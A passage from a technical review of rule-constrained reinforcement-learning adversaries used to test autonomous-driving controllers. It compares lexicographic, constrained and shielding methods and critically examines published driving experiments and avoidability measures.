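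Tercan and Prabhu show another failure in a small maze. The primary objective is to reach a goal, for a reward of 1, and the secondary is to avoid penalty squares. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a penalty square, while a detour takes four and avoids it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first move of the direct route is worth 0.95 and the first move of the detour 0.95³, or 0.857. The agent will consider the detour only if the tolerance is at least 0.093.

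Once the agent is next to the goal, stepping into it is worth 1. Walking into the outer wall, which leaves the agent where it is, is worth 0.95 because the agent could still reach the goal one move later. The secondary objective does not distinguish between these moves, so the tolerance must be below 0.05 or the agent may stay at the wall forever. No tolerance meets both requirements unless the discount factor is below 0.62, far lower than the usual values.

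An adversary that ranks "cause a failure" above lane keeping has the same reward structure. Its main reward comes only at the end, and the lane rule gives it no reason to finish, so it could postpone the attack indefinitely. Ranking the rules first does not necessarily help, because earlier work showed that thresholded Q-learning also fails when the main objective accumulates over time, as seconds above the speed limit do.

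### Projecting the gradients

Tercan and Prabhu use gradients instead of value tables. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves the objective fastest. Their algorithm finds the most important objective still below its threshold, removes any part of its gradient that would harm higher-ranked objectives, and follows what remains.

In an example policy with two parameters, the gradient of the speed rule is (1, 0) and that of the failure goal is (−1, 1). Following the second gradient would worsen the speed rule, because the first parameter would fall. The nearest harmless direction is (0, 1), at right angles to the speed rule's gradient. But a real step has a finite length, and on a curved surface even a step at right angles can worsen the rule. The algorithm therefore keeps the direction at a smaller angle to the rule's gradient. With a maximum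 of 80 degrees, the direction becomes about (0.14, 0.80), which improves both objectives. If no acceptable direction remains, the algorithm stops.

Sufficiently small steps provably preserve the objectives already satisfied, but the proof assumes that the objectives are smooth and concave, and those of a neural-network policy are generally not concave. Seven of ten training runs in one maze task, and four of ten in another, found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes.

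In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a newer projection method on an agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and visit one or two destinations in order of priority. Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm got stuck on the first destination in the two-destination tasks, and the lexicographic version of PPO failed to avoid the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues attribute these failures to thresholds that are hard to set without prior knowledge and to sensitive multiplier settings.

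Their own method completed every objective. For each update, it draws a number N at random and trains only on the N most important objectives, so some updates regularly train only the top ones. If the objectives leave no useful update direction, it drops the least important one and tries again. Without the random draw, the agent favoured the less important destination. None of these projection experiments involved an adversary.

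### A budget for each rule

Constrained learning replaces the ranking with limits:

maximise the expected failure reward, subject to Cᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every rule i.

Cᵢ is the expected violation of rule i and dᵢ its budget. A common method gives each rule a multiplier and updates it by

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(Cᵢ − dᵢ)).

This approach can specify an adversary that speeds in a tenth of its episodes, which a fixed penalty handles badly. If the adversary currently speeds in 30% of them and η is 5, the penalty for speeding rises by 5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1, and it keeps rising until the share falls to 10%. Along the way, the adversary may swing between too much speeding and too little. The limit applies to the average, not to any single episode.

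Researchers have used constrained learning on adversaries, though to keep crashes avoidable and not to enforce traffic rules. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, train the surrounding traffic to

maximise J_φ, subject to J_σ ≥ ε.

J_φ is the discounted sum of the risk to the tested car. J_σ is the discounted sum of a score σ that is negative when no braking or steering could prevent a collision. Changing ε moves the tests closer to or further from the point where a collision becomes unavoidable. Because the constraint applies to a sum, several steps with positive σ can offset one where a collision is unavoidable. The method therefore benefits from a second mechanism that checks each step and, when the adversary comes close to the limit, gives priority to returning to a situation where a collision can be avoided.

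*FREA* (2024) and *SaFeR* (2026) also restrict adversarial traffic according to what the tested car can still avoid. Other studies constrain the driving agent instead of its attacker, as *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does with its two constraints.

Budgets have no order of priority. Suppose both budgets are zero and a blocked lane forces the adversary either to cross a line or to stop where stopping is forbidden. No policy meets both limits, so both multipliers keep growing. Which rule the adversary breaks then depends on the sizes of the violations and the learning rates, not on which rule is more important.

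Tercan and Prabhu point out that a series of constrained problems can restore the ranking. The tester trains with the most important rule alone, then adds the next rule in each new run until the limits cannot all be met. With ten rules this takes up to ten training runs, or about four if the tester uses binary search to find how many rules can be met together. But a failed run does not prove that the limits are incompatible, since the learner may have missed a solution.

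Wongpiromsarn uses the same procedure whether or not a rule's threshold can be met. If some policy keeps the rule's risk below the threshold, the algorithm discards the policies that do not. Otherwise, it minimises the excess before moving to the next rule. It also calculates how far the result could be from the optimum, which requires dividing the space of policies into boxes and having a bound on how quickly each risk can change across that space. Halving the range of each of ten parameters gives 1,024 boxes, so the method suits simple controllers better than neural networks.

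### Blocking actions in advance

A *shield* checks each action before the simulator carries it out. If the lead car is travelling at 29 m/s under a 30 m/s limit, and accelerating would take it to 31 m/s by the next step, the shield removes that action. The adversary chooses among the remaining actions, so it never breaks the rule, even at the start of training.

*Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this technique, also called action masking, to traffic lights. The mask permits only safe signal changes and rules out odd behaviour that would stress drivers. The agent needs fewer samples to learn because it has fewer actions to try, but its final performance can be worse. The controller is an ordinary agent, but the step-by-step mechanism in *ScenePilot* serves a similar purpose for an adversary.

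Strict obedience to the rules during training matters less for an adversary than for a factory robot, because a simulated car that speeds cannot injure anyone. Its main benefit here is to avoid using simulation time on failures that the tester would have to discard.

A shield's effectiveness depends on how accurate its predictions are. The lead car's next speed depends almost entirely on its own action, so a speed limit is easy to enforce. A minimum gap is harder to enforce because it also depends on the tested car, whose controller may be a black box. The shield must then allow for the tested car's worst-case behaviour, and may block many of the close encounters that the test is meant to find.

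To be reliable, the shield must also look far enough ahead to permit only actions that leave a lawful way to continue. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the car is 45 metres from a red light and the shield checks only the next second, it will let the car hold its speed. One second later, the car is 25 metres from the line and cannot stop in time.

Even then, a pedestrian can step out and leave the agent with no permitted action, so the engineer has to provide a fallback. When the rules are ranked, an obvious one is to lift the least important rule first and continue up the ranking until an action becomes available.

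### Rules that need memory

Rules that depend on the past are a problem for shields as well as for Q-learning. For example, if a rule requires a car to leave a junction within five seconds of entering it, a shield cannot determine from the car's position and speed alone whether the car may wait another second.

The remedy is to add the missing information, in this case a clock, to the state. This would also help with the two-second speeding allowance, and Tercan and Prabhu propose it as a direction for research on thresholds. Storing the whole history would also work, but the input would grow with every step.

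The automata that Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai build in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* include such clocks. For the junction rule, a reward machine would work as follows:

1. While the car is outside the junction, the machine is in an accepting state.
2. When the car enters, the machine splits into two branches. One keeps watching for later entries, and the other starts a clock.
3. If the car leaves within five seconds, the second branch moves to a permanent accepting state. If not, it moves to a permanent rejecting state.

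The agent observes the traffic and a list of the clocks and branch states. Its reward at each step is a constant r times the share of the machine's weight in accepting states. With r = 0.1 and the weight split equally, the car earns 0.1 per step before it enters and 0.05 while the clock runs. After that, it earns 0.1 again if it left in time and 0.05 from then on if it did not. The adversary therefore learns about a violation soon after it happens instead of at the end of the episode.

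An agent that earns the full reward at every step has a return of r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + … = 1. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A car that always keeps to the speed limit can reach that value, but a car that enters the junction and leaves in time loses some reward while the clock runs, so the guarantee does not cover it even though it obeys the rule.

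The experiments used five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and moving robot arms. The agent had to visit one region and then another without leaving a safe zone. In a harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. With this deadline, agents with reward machines succeeded in nearly every test episode, while success rates dropped substantially for agents with recorded histories or a recurrent neural network. The rewards also differed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the memory.

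The list of clocks can grow whenever a new deadline begins. The experiments capped it at 50 entries, and the program discards any beyond that, along with their share of the reward.

An engineer could give each ranked rule its own machine and pass the rewards separately to a lexicographic learner. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai leave lexicographic objectives and games between several learning agents to future work. An adversary would need the extension to games only if the tested car were learning at the same time, because otherwise the car is part of the environment.

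### Choosing a method

Keeping objectives separate takes more computing time. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note that planners commonly solve one optimisation problem per objective, so computing time depends heavily on the number of objectives. Their own vehicle planner rounds each violation to a whole number and combines the results into a single number. With eight levels per rule, violations of 2 and 5 become 2 × 8 + 5 = 21, which is correctly lower than the 24 for violations of 3 and 0. This method works for comparing single trajectories, but averaging the combined numbers over many episodes would bring back the trade-offs of a single reward.

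Keeping ranked objectives separate can add little computing time for learning agents. In tests by Skalse and colleagues, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. The projection step used by Qiu and colleagues took about 1 millisecond in the task with one destination and 22 milliseconds with 20 destinations, but 3 seconds with 100.

A tester can also combine methods, for example by using a shield to enforce the speed limit, since violations of it are easy to predict, and a lexicographic learner for the remaining rules. The table compares the methods for an adversary with several ranked rules.

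| Method | Guarantee | Computing cost | Settings to tune | When rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic filtering | None during training; afterwards the ranked optimum, for finite tables and a suitable tolerance | One value table per objective; compares all actions | One tolerance | Breaks the most important rule as little as possible, then the next |
| Lexicographic policy gradient | None during training; afterwards usually a local optimum | One value estimate per objective | A tolerance and, for three objectives, eight learning rates | Keeps higher rules near their best level |
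| Thresholded projection | Small steps preserve satisfied rules, if the objectives are smooth and concave | One gradient per objective, plus the projection | One threshold per rule and a maximum angle | Stops when no safe direction remains |
| Constrained learning | None during training; afterwards average violations within budget, if training converges | One training run, or several to respect a ranking | One budget per rule and the multipliers' learning rate | May have no solution; ignores the ranking |
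| Shielding | No violations during or after training, if predictions are correct and a permitted action exists | A check of the actions at every step | Few, but it needs a predictive model | Needs a fallback |

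## Driving experiments with rule-bound adversaries

Qin and colleagues tested rule-bound adversaries in CARLA, a photo-realistic driving simulator. The 2020 version of their work covers a lead car on a motorway and a car merging from the next lane. The 2021 version adds a lead car at a yellow light. The 2023 paper repeats the 2021 driving results and adds a test of whether trained adversaries can be reused.

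### The lead car

The system under test is the adaptive cruise controller described earlier. It calculates

u = K_p (d − d_safe) + K_d (v_lead − v_follower)

and sets the throttle to u, within fixed limits. K_p and K_d are constants. The lead car has two rules of equal rank, a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s and the speed limit. It tries to bring the distance d below 4.7 metres.

The lead car learned to brake early and hard when the follower started close behind, and gently when it started further back. The formula may explain why gentle braking works. At 15 metres, the first term is 10.3 K_p, so if the two constants are equal, the follower keeps its throttle open until the lead car is 10.3 m/s slower than the follower.

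With a Q-table, the adversary caused 130 failures in 233 training episodes (55.8%), which took 4.8 hours. With deep Q-learning, it caused 130 failures in 237 episodes (54.9%), which took 1.9 hours. The 2020 version attributes the Q-table's longer time to storing and reloading the table, which can reach a gigabyte.

The controller was easy to make fail because the 2023 paper uses 4.7 metres as both the controller's target distance and the threshold for failure. At that distance the gap between the bumpers is 16 centimetres, and the slightest overshoot counts as a failure.

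### The merging car

In the second test, the adversary drives ahead of the tested car in the left lane of a two-lane highway and tries to merge so that the tested car hits it. The tested car either cruises or brakes hard. It predicts the sideways gap a short time ahead as the current gap minus the adversary's sideways speed times the look-ahead time, and it brakes if the predicted gap is at or below the safe distance.

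In some manoeuvres, the adversary first moved left, then made a steep lane change to the right. Qin and colleagues do not explain the initial move left, but it increases the predicted gap, which would keep the tested car cruising for longer.

The adversary's only rule is that it must be in front of the tested car when it merges. Without this rule, the adversary could always drive into the tested car's side. But the printed formula lacks the "always" operator, so it covers only the starting position. An adversary that started in front and then dropped back to ram the tested car would satisfy it. The paper's example episodes include a crash that happens within the rules and one in which the adversary breaks traffic rules by changing lanes aggressively and hitting the tested car.

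### The yellow light

The third test starts with the lead car 30 metres from a yellow light, which turns red after two seconds. The tested car follows the lead car and fails if it is inside the junction while the light is red. The lead car must keep to the speed limit and must also stay out of the junction on red. A rule against the lead car reversing appears in the paper's text but not in its formulas. The adversary used deep Q-learning.

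The tested car uses cruise control until a second calculation tells it to brake. With r as the time left before red, v as its speed and b as its hardest braking, it calculates

d = vr − ½br²

and brakes only if d plus the width of the junction is at least the distance to the light. (The paper prints a plus sign, which makes sense only if the deceleration is a negative number.)

This formula gives the distance the car would cover before the light turns red if it braked now. Its full stopping distance is v²/2b, which can be much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that both cars hold 20 m/s, the follower is 20 metres behind, the junction is 9 metres wide and b is 8 m/s². The paper does not give all of these values.

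| Time until red (s) | Follower's distance to the light (m) | d + junction width (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 33 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 25 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 25 |

The third column is always smaller than the second, so the follower never brakes while the light is yellow. By half a second before red, it can no longer stop in time. The lead car covers 40 metres in the two seconds and leaves the junction just before the light changes, so it breaks no rule. If it had slowed for the yellow light, the cruise controller would have slowed the follower too.

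This is the most useful of the three failures. In the example, the follower could still have stopped one second before red, and engineers could repair the controller by comparing the distance to the light with the real stopping distance. But finding the fault may not require a trained adversary, since any car that drives through the junction at that speed could expose it.

### The same figures for different tests

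The success rates for merging and for the yellow light are unreliable, because the same figures belong to different tests in different versions.

| Training episodes | Success rate | Training time (hours) | Test in the 2020 version | Test in the 2021 and 2023 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 71.71% | 2.53 | Lead car | Merging car |
| 206 | 72.35% | 4.71 | Lead car | Merging car |
| 371 | 75.76% | 9.44 | Lead car | Merging car |
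| 162 | 60.63% | 1.89 | Merging car | Yellow light |
| 247 | 64.08% | 2.59 | Merging car | Yellow light |

The later versions round some of these numbers, but they match too closely to be a coincidence. The 2020 labels are probably right. In that version, the run with 71% to 76% used a looser definition of failure, a distance below 5.5 metres, which explains why the lead car did better than its usual 55%. That run's episodes took 82 to 92 seconds, about the same as other lead-car episodes with a Q-table. If the 2020 labels are right, the success rate at the yellow light is unknown.

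The 2020 and 2023 versions both report the lead-car result of about 55% for the same test, but they describe the test differently. The failure threshold is 5.02 metres in the 2020 version and 4.7 metres in the 2023 version. The reward also changed, from penalising every broken rule to penalising only the most important one. Since every driving success rate in the 2023 paper already appears in the 2020 version, none of them shows how well the newer reward works.

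The example traces still show that an adversary can cause each kind of failure while obeying its rules. The lead car also improved with practice. The counts in the 2020 version imply that it succeeded in 72% of the first 106 episodes of its longest run, 73% of the next 100 and 80% of the last 165. But the figures do not show which of the three tests is hardest, or how much of the success was due to learning. The experiments had no randomly driven car for comparison, and random driving alone caused many collisions in the lead-car test by Doreste and colleagues.

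### How far the rules were tested

The adversaries learned their rules from penalties, and the simulator did not prevent them from breaking those rules. In the 2020 version, when the lead car had a higher minimum speed, it either caused a failure lawfully or broke a rule without causing one in every episode. This makes sense because the lead car attacks by braking, and braking for too long takes it below the minimum. With a minimum close to zero, some episodes ended with neither a failure nor a violation.

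The 2020 version proposes checking trained adversaries with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, and retraining any that fail. The 2023 paper reports no such check.

The ranking of rules hardly mattered in these experiments. The lead car had two equal rules, the merging car had one, and the car at the yellow light had two with no stated order. None of the tests was designed to make rules conflict. The experiments show that rule-bound adversaries are feasible. However, Qin and colleagues did not train an unrestricted adversary on the same tasks, so it is unclear how many failures the rules prevented or whether those failures would have been worth finding.

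### The completeness theorem

The early versions also claim completeness, meaning that the adversaries can find every failure that a conventional search program could find. This claim depends on the random exploration described earlier, which eventually produces every sequence of actions.

Random exploration can take a very long time to produce a particular sequence of actions. If the lead car picks a random action 15% of the time, each of its three accelerations has a probability of at least 0.05, so a particular 20-step sequence has a probability of at least 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, per episode. Deep Q-learning episodes averaged 29 seconds, so at that minimum probability the expected wait would be around 10²⁰ years. The lead-car experiment with deep Q-learning ran for two hours, but even if every action were random, a given sequence would take about 3,200 years on average.

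The theorem is therefore true but gives no practical guarantee. The adversary relies on learning, which can make some failures less likely, so a rare failure that differs from its usual attack may never appear. The theorem also stops applying once training ends, because the trained adversary always takes its preferred action.

### When a trained adversary can be reused

Qin and colleagues prove separate results for reusing a trained adversary from new starting positions and for reusing it after the tested car changes.

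The result for starting positions uses the adversary's *value function*, its estimate of the return from each state. Because the 2023 reward arrives only at the end of an episode, the value of a starting state is the final score multiplied by γᵀ, where T is the length of the episode. If two starting states have nearly the same value, their final scores must be nearly the same too. So if one leads to a lawful failure, the other must as well, since breaking a rule would have led to a much lower score.

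Suppose the adversary has caused a failure by a margin τ. If the estimated value of a new starting state differs by at most β, the margin there is at least

τ − (2α + β) / γᵀ

where α is the largest error in the estimated values. A positive result guarantees a failure. The guarantee weakens as episodes get longer, because γᵀ shrinks. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.37 after 100.

The researchers tested this on the lead car by freezing the trained adversary and running it from new starting states.

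| Largest difference in value (β) | Guaranteed margin | Starting states tested | States that led to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 1,225 | 1,192 (97.3%) |
| 0.2 | −0.089 | 1,633 | 1,565 (95.8%) |
| 0.5 | −0.455 | 1,883 | 1,565 (83.1%) |
| 1 | −1.067 | 3,159 | 1,565 (49.5%) |
| 2 | −2.289 | 3,571 | 1,565 (43.8%) |

In the first row the guaranteed margin is positive, so all 1,225 states should have led to a failure, but 33 did not. The printed margins explain why, since all five fit the formula with τ = 0.156 and α = 0, which assumes no error in the network's estimates. An error of just 0.014 would reduce the first margin to zero. The theorem may well be correct, but testers cannot rely on it unless they know α, which deep Q-learning does not provide. Qin and colleagues compare the guaranteed margin with the *average* margin, which was higher in every row, but the theorem applies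 to each individual state.

The value function still predicted failures well. The number of failures stays at 1,565 from the second row down. Each row appears to include the states in the rows above. If so, 96% of the states within 0.2 led to a failure, and none of the 1,938 states further away did. A tester could use such estimates to choose promising starting positions without simulating them all. The researchers do not report how often the adversary broke its rules in these runs.

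### When the tested car changes

The second result uses *approximate bisimulation*, a relation between two systems in which each can match every move of the other while their states stay within a distance ε of each other. If a new version of the tested car is related to the old one in this way, ε is smaller than the margin τ of the original failure, and training has converged, the adversary will also cause a failure in the new version.

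For the cruise controller, the theorem covers only very small changes. The cars touch only 16 centimetres below the failure threshold, so the margin can be at most about 0.16. The new software would have to keep the car, throughout the episode, within 16 centimetres of where the old software would have put it. Many routine changes to braking would shift the car by more than that. The adversary might still succeed after such a change, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

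### Reuse in the pursuit game

The most extensive tests of reuse used the grid game described earlier, in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader that moves by a fixed rule. The researchers trained the pursuer with PPO on a 4 × 4 grid. It caught the evader from 67.9% of the 240 possible starting positions, compared with an average of 9.8% for ten pursuers that moved at random. They then tested the same pursuer on grids of other sizes.

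| Grid | Trained pursuer | Random pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.3% | 0.3% |

The skill carried over fully to a slightly larger grid but mostly disappeared on the 10 × 10 grid. The trained pursuer was still 28 times as successful there as the random one, but that ratio overstates its advantage. The table appears to use only one random pursuer, which did much worse on the 4 × 4 grid than the average of ten random pursuers.

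Changing how far the evader moved per turn had little effect on how often the pursuer caught it. The evader moved two cells per turn in training. The pursuer caught it from 72.5% of starting positions when it moved three or four cells, and from 67.9% when it moved one.

Two further tests used pursuers trained on a 10 × 10 grid. In one, the researchers took positions from which the pursuer had succeeded and tested it from others with similar values. It succeeded from 97% of positions whose value differed by less than 1, and from all of those within 0.01. In the other, they divided each cell into smaller ones and let the evader use the finer grid while the pursuer kept its old moves. The pursuer succeeded from 89% of starting positions with each cell split 3 × 3, and from 78% with a 5 × 5 split.

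These results support the general idea that a reactive adversary can cope with modest changes. They are weaker evidence about rule-bound driving, because a grid has no braking distances and the researchers report no test of whether the pursuer followed any rules.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the three driving tests or trained adversaries on a long ranked rulebook, but several later studies test parts of the idea.

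The closest experiment is the platoon and motorway one by Chang and colleagues, who cite the 2023 paper. Their adversary succeeds only if it makes other cars crash while keeping a safe distance throughout. A crash that involves the adversary therefore gets no reward, much as a failure with a broken rule gets none under the newer reward of Qin and colleagues. The adversary steers and accelerates freely instead of choosing from three accelerations, and it observes the road through simulated laser scanners. It has a single safety rule, so there is nothing to rank. Chang (2026), in *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the adversary copes with starting positions not seen in training, but gives no figures.

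Xiao and colleagues provide the best evidence on reusing an adversary in more realistic traffic. They trained an adversary against one driving planner, then ran it without retraining against two others and on recordings from other kinds of road. They used the careful-driver model described earlier to judge the collisions.

| Test of the same adversary | Avoidable share of collisions |
|---|---|
| Original planner, city streets | 88.7% |
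| Simplified version of that planner | 87.8% |
| Planner with a different architecture | 86.0% |
| Chinese motorways | 76.4% |
| German roundabouts | 57.5% |

The adversary's collisions remained about as informative when the planner changed, but they were less informative on unfamiliar roads. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this drop is partly due to the curved paths at roundabouts, because their model of a careful driver avoids collisions only by braking. These percentages do not measure how often the adversary caused a collision, so it could have caused fewer collisions with the new planners without any change in the table. The adversary also had no ranked rules to obey.

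Reusing an adversary can fail completely if the tested car has learned from it, as the retrained car of Doreste and colleagues did. The old adversary is then useful only for checking that the fault has not come back, and finding new faults requires training another adversary.

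## Lawful, human-like and avoidable: three restrictions on an adversary

Researchers restrict adversaries by requiring them to obey traffic rules, to drive as people do, or to leave the tested car a way to avoid the crash. An adversary can meet any one of these requirements and fail the other two.

Suppose a lead car on a motorway starts five metres ahead of the tested car, with traffic on both sides. Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the lead car brakes as hard as it can, almost to a standstill, although the road ahead is clear. The lead car obeys both speed rules from the cruise-control test, but people hardly ever drive like this, and the tested car cannot avoid the crash. If the tested car takes half a second to react, it covers 15 metres before braking, so with equally good brakes it would need a gap of 15 metres.

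A driver looking at a phone may miss a red light and drive out from behind a parked lorry into the side of the tested car. Real drivers do this, but it is illegal, and the tested car cannot see the danger in time.

The adversaries in *FREA* learn to leave the tested car a way to escape, but they have no traffic rules or model of human driving. In one example, the tested car dodges an attack and the adversary reverses to try again. In another, the adversary crosses a solid yellow line to attack. An adversary that reversed across such a line towards the tested car, slowly enough for the tested car to pull away, would be avoidable but neither lawful nor human-like.

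The conditions can also conflict. In *KG-ASG*, one adversary causes the crash while up to two others help, for example by blocking the tested car's escape. All three can obey the traffic rules and still leave the tested car no way to avoid the crash.

### Choosing among probable actions

To make an adversary human-like, researchers train a model on recordings of real traffic. The model predicts how probable each next action is, given the road and the recent movements of everyone on it. The adversary then chooses among the probable actions.

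In *SaFeR*, an action is a *motion token*, which combines an acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s² with a turning rate between −1.5 and 1.5 radians per second. Each range has 63 levels, so there are 3,969 tokens. A neural network trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset gives each token a probability, much as a language model does for the next word. The adversary may use only the 20 most probable tokens.

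This limit depends on rank and sets no minimum probability. On an empty straight road, the twentieth token may be something hardly anyone does, while at a busy junction more than 20 tokens may be ordinary. Small departures also compound. Suppose the most probable token always has a probability of 10% and the twentieth 1%. An adversary that picks the twentieth token ten times in a row follows a path ten billion times less probable than the most probable one, although the limit allowed every action.

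Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, limit the distance from the model's prediction instead. Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a traffic scene remains. At each step, an optimiser may replace the predicted trajectories x̃ with more dangerous ones x, provided that

‖x − x̃‖ ≤ √(2κ) σ / |A|

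where σ is the noise level at that step, κ sets how far the scene may depart from what the model has learned, and A is a constant for the step. The limit is loose at first and tightens as the noise falls. When the researchers used the same method to generate ordinary traffic, 72% of scenes were free of collisions, off-road driving and physically impossible motion. Without the limit, only 18% were.

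Realism is harder to maintain when a program controls more of the traffic. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) comb ­ined off-road driving, departures from the recorded paths and unusual accelerations into a realism score between 0 and 1. When the number of controlled vehicles rose from two to ten, the score for its own method fell from 0.92 to 0.58, and the score for an older method, STRIVE, fell from 0.62 to 0.14.

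A better model of human driving can also make crashes more avoidable. The adversary of Xiao and colleagues draws its actions from a mixture of eight distributions, so it can represent several possible next moves by a driver. When a single distribution replaced the mixture, the share of collisions that a careful driver would have avoided fell from 88.7% to 45.2%. The reward, as printed, has no term for avoidability, so much of this difference seems to come from the driving model.

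### Learning from real crashes

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few crashes, so a model trained on them may assign low probability to the mistakes that cause crashes. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore used surveillance videos of real accidents. They selected 144 avoidable crashes from about 1,000 videos, reconstructed the paths of 385 road users, and labelled each manoeuvre as safe, neutral or unsafe.

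A neural network first learned from ordinary recordings to place similar behaviour close together and to separate safe from unsafe behaviour. The researchers then refined it with the crash data. To choose an attack, their program

1. generates 32 plausible paths for the adversary
2. keeps the six that come closest to the paths the tested car took in earlier runs
3. picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

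The known examples in the last step come from the ordinary recordings, so the crash videos influence only how the program measures similarity.

The researchers added this selection step to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL. SEAL's adversaries then accelerated and braked more like recorded drivers (the statistical distance fell from 0.160 to 0.117), while CAT's hardly changed (0.291 to 0.281). The program does not penalise an adversary for leaving the road, because cars in real crashes often do. Such a penalty would make these adversaries more lawful but less like the drivers in the videos.

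### Computing whether a crash is avoidable

The *largest feasible region* is the set of states from which some policy for the tested car can still prevent a collision. *FREA* and *SaFeR* both define it by scoring each state s:

- h(s) = −1 if the gap between the cars is larger than a small distance d
- h(s) = M, a positive number, if the gap is d or less.

The value of a state is then

V(s) = min over policies [ max over time h(sₜ) ].

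V(s) is the value at the worst moment of the drive (the maximum) under the best possible driver (the minimum). If V(s) is zero or less, some possible driver never comes too close, so the state belongs to the region.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 5 m/s² and has no room to swerve. It needs 10 metres to stop. At 15 metres from the obstacle, V is −1. At 8 metres, V is M, because even the best driver would hit the obstacle.

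Engineers cannot find this region by watching the tested car alone. If its controller always brakes too late, the data contain no escapes, so the fault that the test should find makes avoidable crashes look unavoidable. Both methods therefore estimate the values from a fixed dataset of about 300,000 samples, collected from several combinations of driving programs and traffic.

One network learns a value Q(s, a) for each action, with the target

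(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max( h(s), V(s′) ),

where s′ is the next state. Apart from the discount, this is the worse of the present state and the best that can follow.

A second network learns V from the values of the recorded actions. Ideally V would equal the lowest Q of any action, but a network's estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data, so the methods use an average that gives more weight to safer actions. *SaFeR* gives a weight of 0.8 to actions with a Q below the current estimate of V and 0.2 to those with a Q above it.

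This average can be far too cautious. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state lead to an escape (−1) and half to a crash (M = 16). Leaving out the discount,

V = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 16 = 2.4.

The state counts as unavoidable even though half the actions led to safety. With these settings, V would fall to zero only if about 80% of the recorded actions led to an escape. With the settings in *FREA* (a weight of 0.9 and M = 18), the share is about two thirds. These figures follow from the formulas for a single isolated state, whereas a real network also generalises from similar states.

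### When the estimate is wrong

If the network wrongly classes a situation as unavoidable, the adversary backs off and may miss a real fault. The opposite error may lead the adversary to force a crash that no controller could prevent, and engineers will then look for a fault that does not exist.

*FREA* reports that the estimated region changes with d and M, and attributes this mainly to limited data. Both papers choose settings that bring the average V in the data close to zero. This balances safe and unsafe samples but does not show that the network classifies individual states correctly. Maps of the estimated region look plausible, since the dangerous area grows with speed. Neither paper reports checking the estimates against cases where the answer is known, such as the braking example.

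Even a perfect estimate of the feasible region would set a demanding standard, because its definition assumes an ideal driver who reacts instantly. The careful-driver models of Xiao and colleagues include a reaction delay, so some crashes that are avoidable according to the feasible region are unavoidable under these models.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a much simpler test. It calls a crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had five metres of room to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

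v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres.

At 13 m/s, this is 14.5 metres. But if an adversary cuts in half a second before the impact, the road ahead was clear a moment earlier, so the crash counts as avoidable even though the tested car had no reason to brake at that point. The researchers treat a positive result as only weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

### *FREA*: attacking only while an escape remains

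The adversary in *FREA* earns points for approaching a spot on the tested car's planned route, with a bonus of 15 for getting within two metres of that spot. It earns nothing for a collision, and loses 15 points for hitting any other background vehicle.

The adversary learns with PPO. While the tested car is inside the feasible region and stays there, training favours actions that earn more reward for the attack. Otherwise, it favours actions that bring the tested car closer to safety. (The printed formula has the wrong sign for this second case and would reward making the escape harder.)

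The researchers compared this switch with an unrestricted PPO adversary and with one that lost up to one point for each step in which the tested car could not escape. They also included KING, an older method that optimises trajectories directly. The last two columns give the distance between the cars when the tested car lost its last chance to escape before a collision. A shorter distance means that escape remained possible for longer.

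| Adversary | Collision rate, Town 5 | Collision rate, Town 2 | Distance, Town 5 (m) | Distance, Town 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | not tested | 7.5 | not tested |
| Unrestricted PPO | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| PPO with a penalty | 11.3% | 24.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| *FREA* | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 | 4.9 |

The penalty was less effective than the switch, perhaps because an adversary that reached its goal by trapping the tested car for a few steps still gained more than it lost. The distances come from the same value network that guided the training, so they are weaker evidence than the collision rates.

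### *SaFeR*: adding a model of human driving

*SaFeR* combines the feasible region with the list of 20 probable tokens. For each token on the list, the program predicts the next state and calculates a loss:

- the distance between the two cars in metres, if V is zero or less
- V + 50, if V is above zero.

The adversary takes the token with the lowest loss, so it moves as close as it can while leaving the tested car a way out. If every token on the list removes that way out, the adversary still picks from the list, taking the token with the lowest V. Human-likeness therefore ranks above avoidability, and avoidability above the attack. The ranking does not include traffic law, although the driving model presumably learns some of it from the recordings.

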